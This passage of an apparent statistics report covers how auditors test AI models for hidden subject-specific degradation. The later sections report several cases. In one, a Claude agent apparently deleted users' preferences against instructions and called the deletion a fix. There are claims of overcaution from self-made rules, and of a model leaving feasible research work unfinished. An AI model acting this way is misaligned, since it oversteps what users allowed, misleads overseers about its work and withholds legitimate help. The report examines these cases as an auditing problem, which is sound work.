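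The fresh questions also have to be the same kind as those in the screen. If the screen used multiple-choice questions on contract law and the confirmation uses essay questions, a different result may reflect the format. Few public benchmarks have 1,200 questions on one subject, so the auditor will probably have to write most of the confirmation sample. It is safest to give the question writers the original description of the subject and a few sample questions, without the model's answers. Writers who have read the failures will tend to write more questions like them, and the test will then cover a narrower subject than the report names. An auditor can test the narrower subject if they define it before writing the questions and report it under that name.

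Both stages should test the same version of the model. Repantis and colleagues used a dated snapshot of Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout. If a provider updates the model between stages, the update might fix a real deficit, which the auditor would then mistake for a false alarm. Where a provider offers no fixed version, the auditor can shorten the gap between stages and retest some unflagged subjects in the second stage to check whether scores have shifted overall. The auditor should also not tell the provider which subjects were flagged until the second stage is finished.

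Before asking the first fresh question, the auditor should write down the list of subjects, the number of questions, the test, the cut-off and the treatment of refusals. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to change these choices after seeing results, as in the first stage. If every subject that isn't confirmed gets a second test on another 1,000 questions, the chance of a false alarm roughly doubles. Dropping a batch of questions as unsuitable after seeing that the model did well on it would raise that chance at least as much. An auditor who wants to look at the results along the way and stop early needs the methods in the next section. Using the holdout errors to tune the list of properties or the thresholds turns the holdout set into more discovery data, and Repantis and colleagues say nobody should do it.

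With 24 subjects and disagreement on 20% of the questions, people would regrade about 4,800 disagreements, which is feasible. When they regrade blind, they should also not know which subjects were flagged. Mixing in a few subjects that passed the screen keeps them from assuming that every subject they see was flagged.

Fresh questions correct for chance in the first sample, but not for errors in grading or in the baseline. Blind grading matters more here than in the screen because, with a larger sample, a smaller grading error is enough to confirm a false deficit. The grader described earlier misread one model's chemical notation and created a false deficit of 4.3 points. The second-stage cut-off is 4.1 points, so that subject would be confirmed more than half the time if it reached this stage. A baseline that is 4 points too high has almost the same effect.

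At this stage, a tolerance margin protects against such errors with little loss of power. If the auditor tests whether the deficit exceeds 3 points, the cut-off rises to 7.1 points and the expected number of confirmed subjects falls only from 9.4 to 9.2. The same margin in the original scan reduced power from 93.5% to 71.5%, so it makes sense to apply the margin only when confirming flagged subjects.

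### When a flag is not confirmed

In the running example, more than half of the flagged subjects will fail the second test, and nearly all of those that fail will be intact. The auditor should expect these failures, and a provider cannot fairly use them to discredit the findings for the subjects that pass.

What a failure says about a particular subject depends on the size of the deficit in question:

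| True deficit | Chance of failing the second test |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 77% |
| 5 points | 25% |
| 10 points | less than 1 in 50,000 |

A failed confirmation therefore nearly rules out a 10-point deficit, but not a 3-point deficit, which would usually fail confirmation. The auditor should report the 95% interval for the deficit instead of calling the subject fine. If the model scores 2 points below the baseline on the fresh questions, that interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points.

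To clear a subject, the auditor needs a test in the other direction. They can choose a limit beforehand, such as 5 points, and declare the deficit smaller than the limit if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below it. With 1,000 questions, the measured deficit must be under 2.7 points, as it would be for 97% of intact subjects. A subject with a true deficit of 5 points would be wrongly cleared 5% of the time.

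A small holdout set can't establish that there is no difference. In a separate analysis of the LongBench v2 questions, Repantis and colleagues found that the model's error rate was 36 points lower on texts that mentioned many names. On the holdout set, the difference was 5 points. They say selection may have exaggerated the first figure, but they don't take the second as evidence that there is no difference. With 58 holdout questions divided about equally between the two groups, the standard error would be around 13 points, so a true difference of 25 points would be compatible with the holdout result.

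The auditor asked only 200 questions on each of the 276 or so subjects that passed the screen, fewer than on those that failed the confirmation. On average, 0.6 of the subjects that passed are degraded by 10 points. If the true deficits were 5 points, more than half of the degraded subjects would be in this group, and the second stage would miss them because it tests only flagged subjects.

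## Testing in rounds and rescanning new model versions

The two-stage design keeps its error rate because the auditor fixes the number of fresh questions before asking the first one. An auditor may instead want to check results as they arrive and stop once a subject looks bad, and will usually want to rescan when the provider releases a new version. Both practices create more opportunities for false alarms.

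### Stopping as soon as a subject looks bad

Suppose the auditor plans 1,000 questions on a subject, runs the 5% test after every 200, and stops at the first significant result. An intact subject then fails one of the five tests about 13% of the time, so 290 intact subjects produce about 38 false alarms, instead of the 14.5 expected if each were tested once.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false positive. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, someone who stops the first time the p-value drops below a fixed level is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually if the sample size has no limit. In the paper's simulations, the error rate after 10,000 observations was more than twice the stated rate under every stopping rule tested.

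The auditor can correct for the number of checks by using a stricter significance level for each one. With five checks at the 5% level, the error rate is at most 25%. At the 1% level, it is at most 5%. *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) describes a variation in which the test stops only after r significant results. The error rate is then at most the sum of the levels divided by r, so an auditor who requires two significant results out of five can run each check at the 2% level and still keep the error rate at or below 5%. In both cases, the auditor must fix the number of checks in advance.

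### Twelve scans of an honest provider

As noted earlier, one in ten BH scans at 10% falsely accuses an honest provider. If the auditor runs such a scan every month and the scans are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%.

Exact tests on small counts would lower the figure somewhat. Even the stricter two-stage design with Bonferroni at 5% has up to a 46% chance of at least one false accusation over twelve scans.

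Asking the same questions every month would reduce the number of separate chances for a false flag, but it could also repeat the same error. If the contract law questions happen to suit the baseline model, contract law may look degraded in every scan. Twelve flags in a row would seem like overwhelming evidence, even though they all came from one unlucky set of questions.

The auditor could limit the false discovery rate for the whole year to 10% by running each monthly BH scan at 10%/12, or 0.83%. In the running example, each scan would then find fewer than three of the ten degraded subjects on average, instead of 6.3. This also requires setting the number of scans in advance, which an auditor who follows a provider indefinitely can't do.

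### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values let the auditor keep collecting evidence without deciding in advance when to stop. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the subject is intact. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the tester can't expect to profit from if the null is true.

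In a subject scan, the auditor can bet on the questions where the two models disagree, which for an intact subject are fair coin tosses, as in McNemar's exact test. The auditor starts with $1 and stakes half of the current money on the baseline being the model that is right. The money is multiplied by 1.5 if it is and by 0.5 if it isn't, so on average it stays the same. The e-value is the money the auditor has at the end. The subject with 30 disagreements against the audited model and 10 in its favor has an e-value of

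1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ = 187.

The auditor can stop at any time because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable. If the auditor plans to stop at $20, the expected final amount for an intact subject is still at most $1, so an intact subject reaches $20 at most one time in 20. If the auditor flags subjects when their e-values reach 20, each intact subject therefore has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, however often the auditor looks. A subject with a 10-point deficit takes about 120 questions on average to reach an e-value of 20.

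An auditor who doesn't need this freedom loses some power by using e-values. An e-value of 187 converts to a p-value of 1/187, or about 0.005, while McNemar's exact test gives 0.0011 for the same answers.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried a betting test on a related problem, checking whether a service that resells access to AI models secretly sends some requests to a different model. At the 5% significance level and with 30% of the traffic diverted, the test needed an average of about 28 queries when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and about 68 when it was a distinct model. It detected both kinds of substitution in more than 99% of runs. When the substitute differed only in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, the test detected it in about 1% of runs of 200 queries. The paper's fixed-size test needed a similar number of queries,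 so the main benefit of the betting test was being able to stop at any point.

### Combining p-values from several rounds

An auditor who already has p-values can convert them. *E-values* (2019) gives a family of formulas for this:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1), for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.

The result is a valid e-value because its average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.5/√0.01 = 5. A p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, which is neutral, and any higher p-value counts in the model's favor.

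A smaller κ gives larger e-values for very small p-values and smaller e-values for large ones. With κ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 398 instead of 50, but a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.19 instead of 0.71. The auditor can't pick the best κ after seeing the p-value. For p = 0.01, that would give an apparent e-value of 8. Averaging the formula over all values of κ is valid and gives 4.5.

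If three rounds of fresh questions each produce a p-value of 0.01, which converts to an e-value of 5, the auditor can multiply the e-values to get 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. This is like betting all the winnings from one round on the next. Multiplying is valid if each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Reusing old questions would break this condition. The auditor could then average the e-values instead. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) notes that averaging is always valid, but here the average would be only 5.

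P-values do not multiply in this way. For an intact subject, the product of two independent p-values is below 0.05 about 20% of the time. Methods such as Fisher's combine p-values correctly, and Fisher's turns three p-values of 0.01 into about 0.0001. That is much stronger evidence than an e-value of 125, but it is valid only if the auditor decided on three rounds beforehand.

### The e-BH procedure

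Wang and Ramdas also proposed e-BH, a version of BH for e-values. With m subjects and an FDR target of q, the auditor

1. sorts the e-values from largest to smallest;
2. finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(k × q);
3. flags the k subjects with the largest e-values, or none if there is no such k.

If e-BH flags R subjects, each flagged subject has an e-value of at least m/(R × q). Each false alarm makes up 1/R of the list, and this share is at most q/m times that subject's e-value. The expected e-value of an intact subject is at most 1, so each intact subject contributes at most q/m to the FDR, and all m₀ intact subjects together contribute at most q × m₀/m. Nothing in this proof depends on how the subjects are related, so e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence and needs no equivalent of the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

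E-BH also permits choices that would invalidate BH. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the auditor can use the results so far to decide which subjects to question next, stop at any time, and then run e-BH on the current e-values. They can also publish only part of the resulting list, provided every published subject meets the threshold for a list of that shorter length. To publish only two biology subjects from a scan of 300, the auditor needs an e-value of at least 1,500 for each.

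The e-value thresholds are high. With 300 subjects and a 10% target, a single flag needs an e-value of 3,000, and ten flags need 300 each. For ten flags, BH requires p-values of at most 0.0033, which corresponds to a measured deficit of 8.6 points on 200 questions. To convert to an e-value of 300 with κ = 0.5, a single p-value must be about 0.000003, which corresponds to a deficit of 14.4 points.

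An auditor who expects 10-point deficits can do better by using the ratio of the two normal densities, which is exp(d − 5) for a measured deficit of d points. This ratio is also an e-value and reaches 300 at 10.7 points. With it, e-BH finds about three of the ten degraded subjects after one round, still only half as many as BH.

Further rounds make up for this. Suppose that after the first round the auditor drops every subject with an e-value below 1 and asks 400 more questions on each of the roughly 26 that remain. The whole audit then takes about 70,000 questions and finds about nine of the ten degraded subjects. The two-stage design does about as well with 72,000 questions, but it doesn't let the auditor stop early or add another round.

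This result depends on a good guess about the size of the deficit. If the degraded subjects had lost only 5 points, bets designed for a 10-point loss would typically not grow. The auditor can protect against a bad guess by averaging an e-value designed for 5 points with one designed for 10. The average is always at least half the larger of the two.

Multiplying e-values across rounds also compounds small errors in the baseline. Wang and Ramdas show that if the expected e-value of an intact subject is as high as 1 + ε instead of 1, the limit on the FDR rises by the same factor. A baseline that is 1 point too high raises the expected value of exp(d − 5) to 2.7, so a 10% limit becomes 27%. After three rounds the factor is 20, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it meaningless. A tolerance margin is therefore even more useful when the auditor tests in rounds.

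### DISCO and searches without a fixed list

Madras and colleagues applied the e-BH correction to their searches, in which one AI model looks for behavior patterns in another. They used half of the queries for the original search and the other half for fresh tests of the patterns it reported, then converted the p-values with the formula above. The correction reduced the share of false findings to around the 10% target, but it also removed an average of 36% of the true findings.

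The correction worked better on text tasks than on image tasks. On text tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, the average false share was 2% or less for every method. On image tasks, the averages ranged from 7% to 19%, and one method reached 29% on a single task. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the reported patterns were not valid, testable hypotheses, a problem that a statistical correction can't fix.

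E-BH loses power in such a search because the auditor must set m, the number of hypotheses, before starting. The proof treats m as a constant and fails if m depends on the results. The auditor therefore has to set m to an upper limit. If they allow for 1,000 hypotheses but test only 300, flagging ten of them requires each to have an e-value of at least 1,000 instead of 300.

Madras and colleagues developed DISCO to use the actual number of hypotheses tested. It stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset maximum (50 in the experiments) or after a fixed number of rounds (three). It also restricts the searching model, which in the standard version sees only the broad range that each e-value falls into and none of the target model's answers. This limits how far the results can influence the number of hypotheses, and a slightly adjusted e-BH threshold accounts for the remaining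 influence.

They compared DISCO with a similar method that sets an upper limit in advance, counting a finding as verified if it was significant at the 5% level on 100 new queries:

| Tasks | Verified findings, upper limit set in advance | Verified findings, DISCO |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Images | 4.1 | 6.9 |

The estimated false share was about 1% or less for both methods. The hardest image task involved reflecting visual patterns. DISCO made little difference there, with both methods verifying about one finding.

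Most of this gain would not carry over to a subject scan. An auditor with a fixed list of 300 subjects already knows m and can use ordinary e-BH. DISCO would be more useful to an auditor who adds subjects during the audit, for example by splitting stereochemistry off from organic chemistry, provided that the results influence the choice of subjects only in the ways DISCO allows.

### An error budget for an unending series

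An auditor could also multiply a subject's e-values across versions of a model, but the product tests whether the subject was intact in every version. A large product doesn't show which version was degraded. Intact versions also shrink the product. With the e-value exp(d − 5), each intact round typically multiplies the product by about 0.007, so a degradation that begins in the seventh month might go unnoticed for a long time. It makes more sense to start over with a new e-value for each version and limit the errors across the whole series.

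Foster and Stine (2008), in *α‐investing*, proposed a budget of permitted error. The auditor starts with a small budget, loses some of it with each test that finds nothing, and regains some with each flag. A test at level α that finds nothing reduces the budget by α/(1 − α). *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that the auditor can keep testing indefinitely without the levels shrinking toward zero, as long as discoveries continue.

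Alpha-investing limits the marginal FDR, the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flags. Foster and Stine acknowledge that this criterion is weaker than the FDR. Suppose half of all audits each produce 100 flags, five of them false, and the other half each produce only one flag, which is false. The marginal FDR is 3/50.5, or about 6%, but the FDR is 52.5%.

Javanmard and Montanari proved in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) that a broad class of these rules also controls the FDR itself if the p-values are independent and an additional flag never makes later tests stricter. *SAFFRON* (2018) notes that the original form of alpha-investing doesn't meet the second condition and gives a version that does.

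LORD, one of Javanmard and Montanari's rules, sets each level according to the time since the last flag. Suppose the auditor runs one test on each version, with the null hypothesis that no subject is degraded. The test's p-value is 300 times the smallest of the 300 subject p-values. For an FDR of 10%, the auditor can start with a budget of 5% and earn 5% for each flag. The levels are 5% times 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, fractions that add up to 1, and the sequence restarts after each flag.

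| Version | Level | p-value | Result | Budget afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.30 | no flag | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.04 | no flag | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 0.002 | flag | 6.25% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.60 | no flag | 3.75% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 0.006 | flag | 7.9% |

Version 5 gets a flag only because version 3 did. Without the earlier flag, its level would have been 0.17%, below its p-value of 0.6%. As with BH, an auditor could abuse this by including openly restricted subjects, each of which would almost certainly be flagged and add another 5% for use in later tests.

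If the provider is honest throughout, the levels before the first flag add up to at most 5%, so the chance of ever making a false accusation is at most 5%, however many versions the auditor scans. With monthly BH scans, that chance is 72% in a single year.

The test becomes stricter as versions pass without a flag. In the first version, a subject is flagged if its measured deficit reaches 11.9 points. By the twelfth version without a flag, the deficit must reach 15 points. If ten subjects have lost 10 points, the chance of detecting a problem falls from 96% to 45%. The auditor can choose fractions that shrink more slowly, but the levels at the start are then stricter.

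The guarantee also requires the p-values of intact versions to be independent of each other and of the other versions' p-values, so each scan needs fresh questions. Javanmard and Montanari give a modified rule that allows any dependence, but it sets stricter significance levels as the series goes on.

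## Weighing false accusations against missed degradation

The corrections above let an auditor choose how many false alarms to risk. The right number depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with a missed degradation. Even a rough estimate of that ratio is enough to work out how strong the evidence should be before the auditor publishes.

### How sure to be before publishing

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a subject is truly degraded. Write C_false for the harm of accusing the provider wrongly and C_miss for the harm of leaving a real degradation unreported. Publishing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Publishing is the better choice when

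p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

If a false accusation and a missed degradation are equally harmful, the auditor should publish any flag that is more likely real than not. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful, the auditor should publish only flags with at least a 90% chance of being real.

The p in this rule is one minus the local false discovery rate. In the running example, it equals exp(d − 5)/(29 + exp(d − 5)) for a measured deficit of d points. The auditor should therefore publish deficits above 8.4 points if the two harms are equal, and only those above 10.6 points if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed degradation.

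The auditor can also run the rule backwards, to find the ratio of harms that would justify a given cut-off:

| Cut-off | Chance that a subject exactly at the cut-off is degraded | When this cut-off is the best one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5.2 points | 4% | a miss is 24 times as harmful as a false accusation |
| BH at 10%, 8.95 points | 64% | a false accusation is 1.8 times as harmful as a miss |
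| Bonferroni at 5%, 11.3 points | 95% | a false accusation is about 20 times as harmful as a miss |

These ratios hold only if ten subjects have each lost 10 points. If only one subject had, the best cut-off when both errors are equally harmful would rise from 8.4 to 10.7 points. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for several guesses about the losses.

### The total cost of each method

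The auditor compares methods by adding up the expected harm from false accusations and missed degradations under each one. In the table, one missed degradation counts as one unit of harm.

| Method | False alarms | Missed, out of 10 | Total cost, equal harms | Total cost, false accusation nine times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No correction, 5% level | 14.5 | 0.65 | 15.1 | 131 |
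| BH at 10% | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.05 | 6.65 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Two stages, Bonferroni at 5% | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Publishing the uncorrected list is worse than publishing nothing, even if a false accusation is only as harmful as a missed degradation. BH does better than Bonferroni when the harms are equal, but Bonferroni does better once a false accusation is more than about 4.8 times as harmful as a miss. At nine times, BH is barely better than publishing nothing. Neither method is far from the best that a single cut-off could do, which is a total harm of 4.2 when the harms are equal and 6.8 at the nine-to-one ratio.

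The two-stage design has by far the lowest loss in the table, but it uses 24,000 extra questions, which the loss doesn't account for. If the one-stage methods also get 84,000 questions in total, Bonferroni's loss falls to 4.4 with equal harms and 4.8 with the nine-to-one ratio. BH's loss falls to 2.5 with equal harms but stays at 9.7 with the nine-to-one ratio. With more questions, BH misses fewer degraded subjects, but it also flags more subjects, and the number of false alarms grows with the list. The two-stage design still has the lowest loss when all the methods use the same number of questions.

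If a false accusation and a missed degradation are equally harmful, moving from BH on 60,000 questions to the two-stage design saves 3.7 units. The extra questions are worth buying if the auditor would pay for about 6,500 questions to avoid one missed degradation. Their price should include writing them, running the baseline model and regrading the disagreements by hand.

The analysis so far treats every false accusation as equally harmful. In practice, the first one may do most of the harm, because the provider can use it to discredit the rest of the report. The chance of making any false accusation then matters more than the number made. In the running example, about half of all BH lists contain at least one false accusation, compared with 3% of two-stage reports.

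The harm of a miss also varies by subject. An undetected deficit in drug dosages could injure someone, while one in film history probably couldn't. An auditor can require less evidence to flag a deficit in drug dosages, as long as they set that threshold before seeing the scores.

### The sabotage complaints of November 2026

There are few real figures for these harms. A wave of complaints about Anthropic in November 2026 gives some idea of what happens when users make accusations without a controlled test.

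Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, came out on November 9 and were announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that during training it limited advances in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. The new models therefore perform at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic added that it does not alter related skills, such as ordinary machine learning research, while serving the models to users.

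*One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on November 24, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research at every stage. Others soon posted evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes a comparison by Astropulse, a pixel artist who trains image models. A model he built with Claude's help still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000.

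That gap is large, but it comes from one project with each assistant. Projects can turn out differently for many reasons, and without repeats nobody can estimate how much they vary by chance.

Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, had Neon review the company's code. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. When asked how he had framed the task, Kozloski said he had told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That wording made Neon more likely to report sabotage. He would have needed to also give Neon comparable code by other models, with the models' names removed, to learn how often it reports sabotage where there is none.

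Keeper's work logs are better evidence. According to Kozloski's account, relayed by Freedom Bunker, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later one of its agents deleted them, although a review agent had said a human should decide, and Claude reported the change as a fix. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. If the account is accurate, Claude went against its instructions and didn't properly report it. The logs don't show why, or whether another model would have done so less often. The rule that deleted the preferences also discarded those for features the matching model doesn't track, such as freckles, so an overly broad rule may explain part of the damage.

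### Asking the model proves nothing

Schirano also said that Claude admits its mistakes when he confronts it. Breunig objects that a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even for a good decision. He says that asking a model why it did something can reveal a forgotten instruction, but the answer needs checking. An auditor should treat a confession as a lead, for instance by adding the subject to the list of suspects before the next scan.

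Breunig had seen no full traces or repeatable experiments. He cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, but considers the claims of silent, active sabotage unsubstantiated. His explanation is that developers now train models to act without asking, so the models make many choices that users never see. In his own experiments, Claude had silently changed several variables at once, and he had similar problems with GPT and GLM. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this.

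The complaints also had a selection problem. Suppose 100,000 developers use a model for machine learning, and one project in a thousand goes wrong in a way that resembles sabotage. A hundred developers will have a striking story, and they are the most likely to post. This is the same problem as in a subject scan, except that nobody knows how many tests there were.

### What Anthropic denied and admitted

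Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, said the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving them. He attributed some of the reports to what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, he said Anthropic had also seen this in its own work, including with Opus 5.5, which lacks the latest training changes.

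He also confirmed the announced limits on kernel work and called the hidden safeguards in Fable 5 a mistake. The same Russian report cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, which describes a separate reliability problem. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests of medium and high difficulty, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. So some users probably did get worse research results, whatever the cause.

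A subject scan could have separated some of these claims. Against Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 should show roughly no deficit on kernel optimization. But if Fable 5.2 has improved by 5 points in most subjects, kernel optimization will show a deficit of about 5 points once the auditor subtracts the median change. That flag would be correct, but it would add nothing to what Anthropic had already announced. A deficit in ordinary machine learning research would be more serious, because Anthropic said its training changes had not affected that subject.

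The visible harm to Anthropic was distrust. Schirano built a tool that sends Claude's work to competing models. Breunig concludes that people working at the leading edge of AI no longer trust the company, and he mainly blames the episode in June. A provider that has hidden a degradation once will find it harder to refute a later accusation, even a false one. None of these accounts gives a figure for lost customers.

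There is even less evidence about auditors, and no study seems to have measured how much credibility an AI auditor loses after retracting a finding. Anonymous complaints on social media are a poor substitute because the people who post them have little reputation to lose. The nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration, so an auditor should check whether the decision changes at three to one or thirty to one.

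### When a model seemed to get worse

A 2023 dispute shows that a test's design can lead to a false accusation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) reported the results of asking two versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

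Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. The model's default guess had changed, and the test had recorded this as a collapse in ability. They objected similarly to a programming result. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted such code as failing to run without checking whether the code itself was right.

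A drop of 95 points on 500 questions is more than 20 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. It would pass any correction for multiple testing and any retest on more prime numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. The behavior had clearly changed, but the size of the change depended heavily on the choice of questions.

Users also complained about Claude in 2024. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic investigated that August, found no widespread problem, and said it had changed neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor the system that runs it. The article suggests that users had grown used to the model and expected more of it, and that answers naturally vary. No fault was found, though nobody showed that the complaints were wrong.

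### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Similar complaints in late August 2025 turned out to be partly right. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality on purpose, but it confirmed two bugs affecting Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 and was still investigating reports about Claude Opus 4.1.

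Later in September, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which traced the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults. One fault began on August 5 by sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

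Anthropic acknowledged its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. It then planned more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve users.

A subject scan might well have missed the first fault too. Suppose misrouting lowers a question's chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy drops by 0.08 points, less than half the standard error of the average over all 60,000 questions in the running example. Splitting the results by subject wouldn't help, because the fault had nothing to do with subject. But some users fared much worse than average, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later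 requests were likely to go there too.

For about a month, some users got worse answers and had no way to know whether they were imagining it. The missed degradation harmed these users, though Anthropic didn't estimate how much. The episode also makes complaints harder to use as evidence. The complaints in 2024 and 2025 were much alike, as were the company's first denials of deliberate degradation, but an investigation found faults only in 2025.

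### Audits that name employers and hospitals

Auditors in other fields have had to decide how much evidence to require before accusing an institution by name. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters tested 108 of the largest American employers for discrimination by sending them more than 83,000 fictitious job applications. They randomly assigned the applicants' characteristics, including names that employers would probably read as Black or white. On average, applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response.

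Controlling the FDR at 5%, they found that 23 of the 108 companies discriminated against Black applicants. At that level, about one of the 23 would be a false alarm on average. Their baseline was also much stronger than most available to an AI auditor. They assigned the names at random, so applications with Black and white names did not differ systematically in anything else.

Kline, Rose and Walters did not name the companies until a second paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), which graded 97 of the employers. The grades depend on a choice much like the cost rule. In the main version, they treated ranking two companies the wrong way round as four times as bad as failing to rank them correctly. For a single pair, this means giving one company a worse grade only if there is at least an 80% chance that it deserves it, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. They published the uncertainty about each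 company alongside its grade.

In *Use of the False Discovery Rate When Comparing Multiple Health Care Providers* (2008), Hayley Jones, David Ohlssen and David Spiegelhalter took their example from death rates after heart surgery in New York State hospitals from 2000 to 2002, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They recommended controlling the FDR, arguing that the usual 5% level flags too many hospitals by chance and that Bonferroni is generally too strict for this purpose.

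The hospital comparison is closer to a subject scan in one respect, because patients aren't assigned to hospitals at random. If the adjustment misses something that makes one hospital's patients sicker, that hospital will look worse than it is, as a subject does when its baseline is too high. Investigators should therefore inspect a flagged hospital's records before blaming its surgeons.

Both groups chose the FDR over the FWER, but their choice doesn't settle which one AI audits should control. BH has more power when real effects are common. More than a fifth of the employers were flagged at a strict level, while only one subject in thirty is degraded in the running example.

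### The argument against correcting at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that corrections make researchers miss real effects, and that the usual case for them assumes that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thought this assumption undermined empirical research, which presumes that nature follows regular laws. He also argued that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

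Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful* (1991). They agreed with him when the only aim is to report and interpret data, provided that researchers give up the usual frequentist interpretation of their statistics. But they argued that when researchers use the data to make a set of decisions, estimates adjusted by some form of shrinkage can be a better basis.

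This distinction fits a subject scan well. An auditor can follow Rothman by publishing the measured deficit and ordinary interval for all 300 subjects, stating clearly that they are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Naming 24 subjects as degraded, however, is a decision, and in the running example 61% of those accusations would be false. Rothman's objection to treating chance as the first explanation is also weaker here than in epidemiology, because a filter on a few subjects may leave performance on all the others completely unchanged.

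His point about leads remains strong. The two-stage design follows it, because a wrong lead results in extra questions from the auditor rather than a public accusation.

### A watch list before a public finding

An auditor can use one threshold for putting a subject on a watch list and a different one for publishing a finding. Being on the watch list means the subject needs attention but the evidence isn't good enough for an accusation.

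BH at 10% suits the watch list. In the running example, it lists about seven subjects. Its cut-off implies that a wrong entry is 1.8 times as harmful as a missing one, which seems reasonable if the list stays private. If the auditor publishes the list, readers may treat every entry as an accusation, whatever its heading, and the threshold should then be closer to 90%.

The auditor can deposit a dated copy of the private list with someone independent, so that nobody can later claim the auditor rewrote it. It makes sense to break the secrecy for a subject like drug dosages, where waiting could injure someone. The auditor could warn affected users at once and explain that the result is still unconfirmed.

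The second test should cover all 24 subjects that fail the 5% screen, even though only seven are on the watch list. Retesting those seven would take 7,000 fresh questions and confirm about 6.3 degraded subjects. Retesting the other 17 would take about 17,000 more and confirm another 3.1, or one for every 5,500 questions. An auditor who can't run that many questions should start with the watch list.

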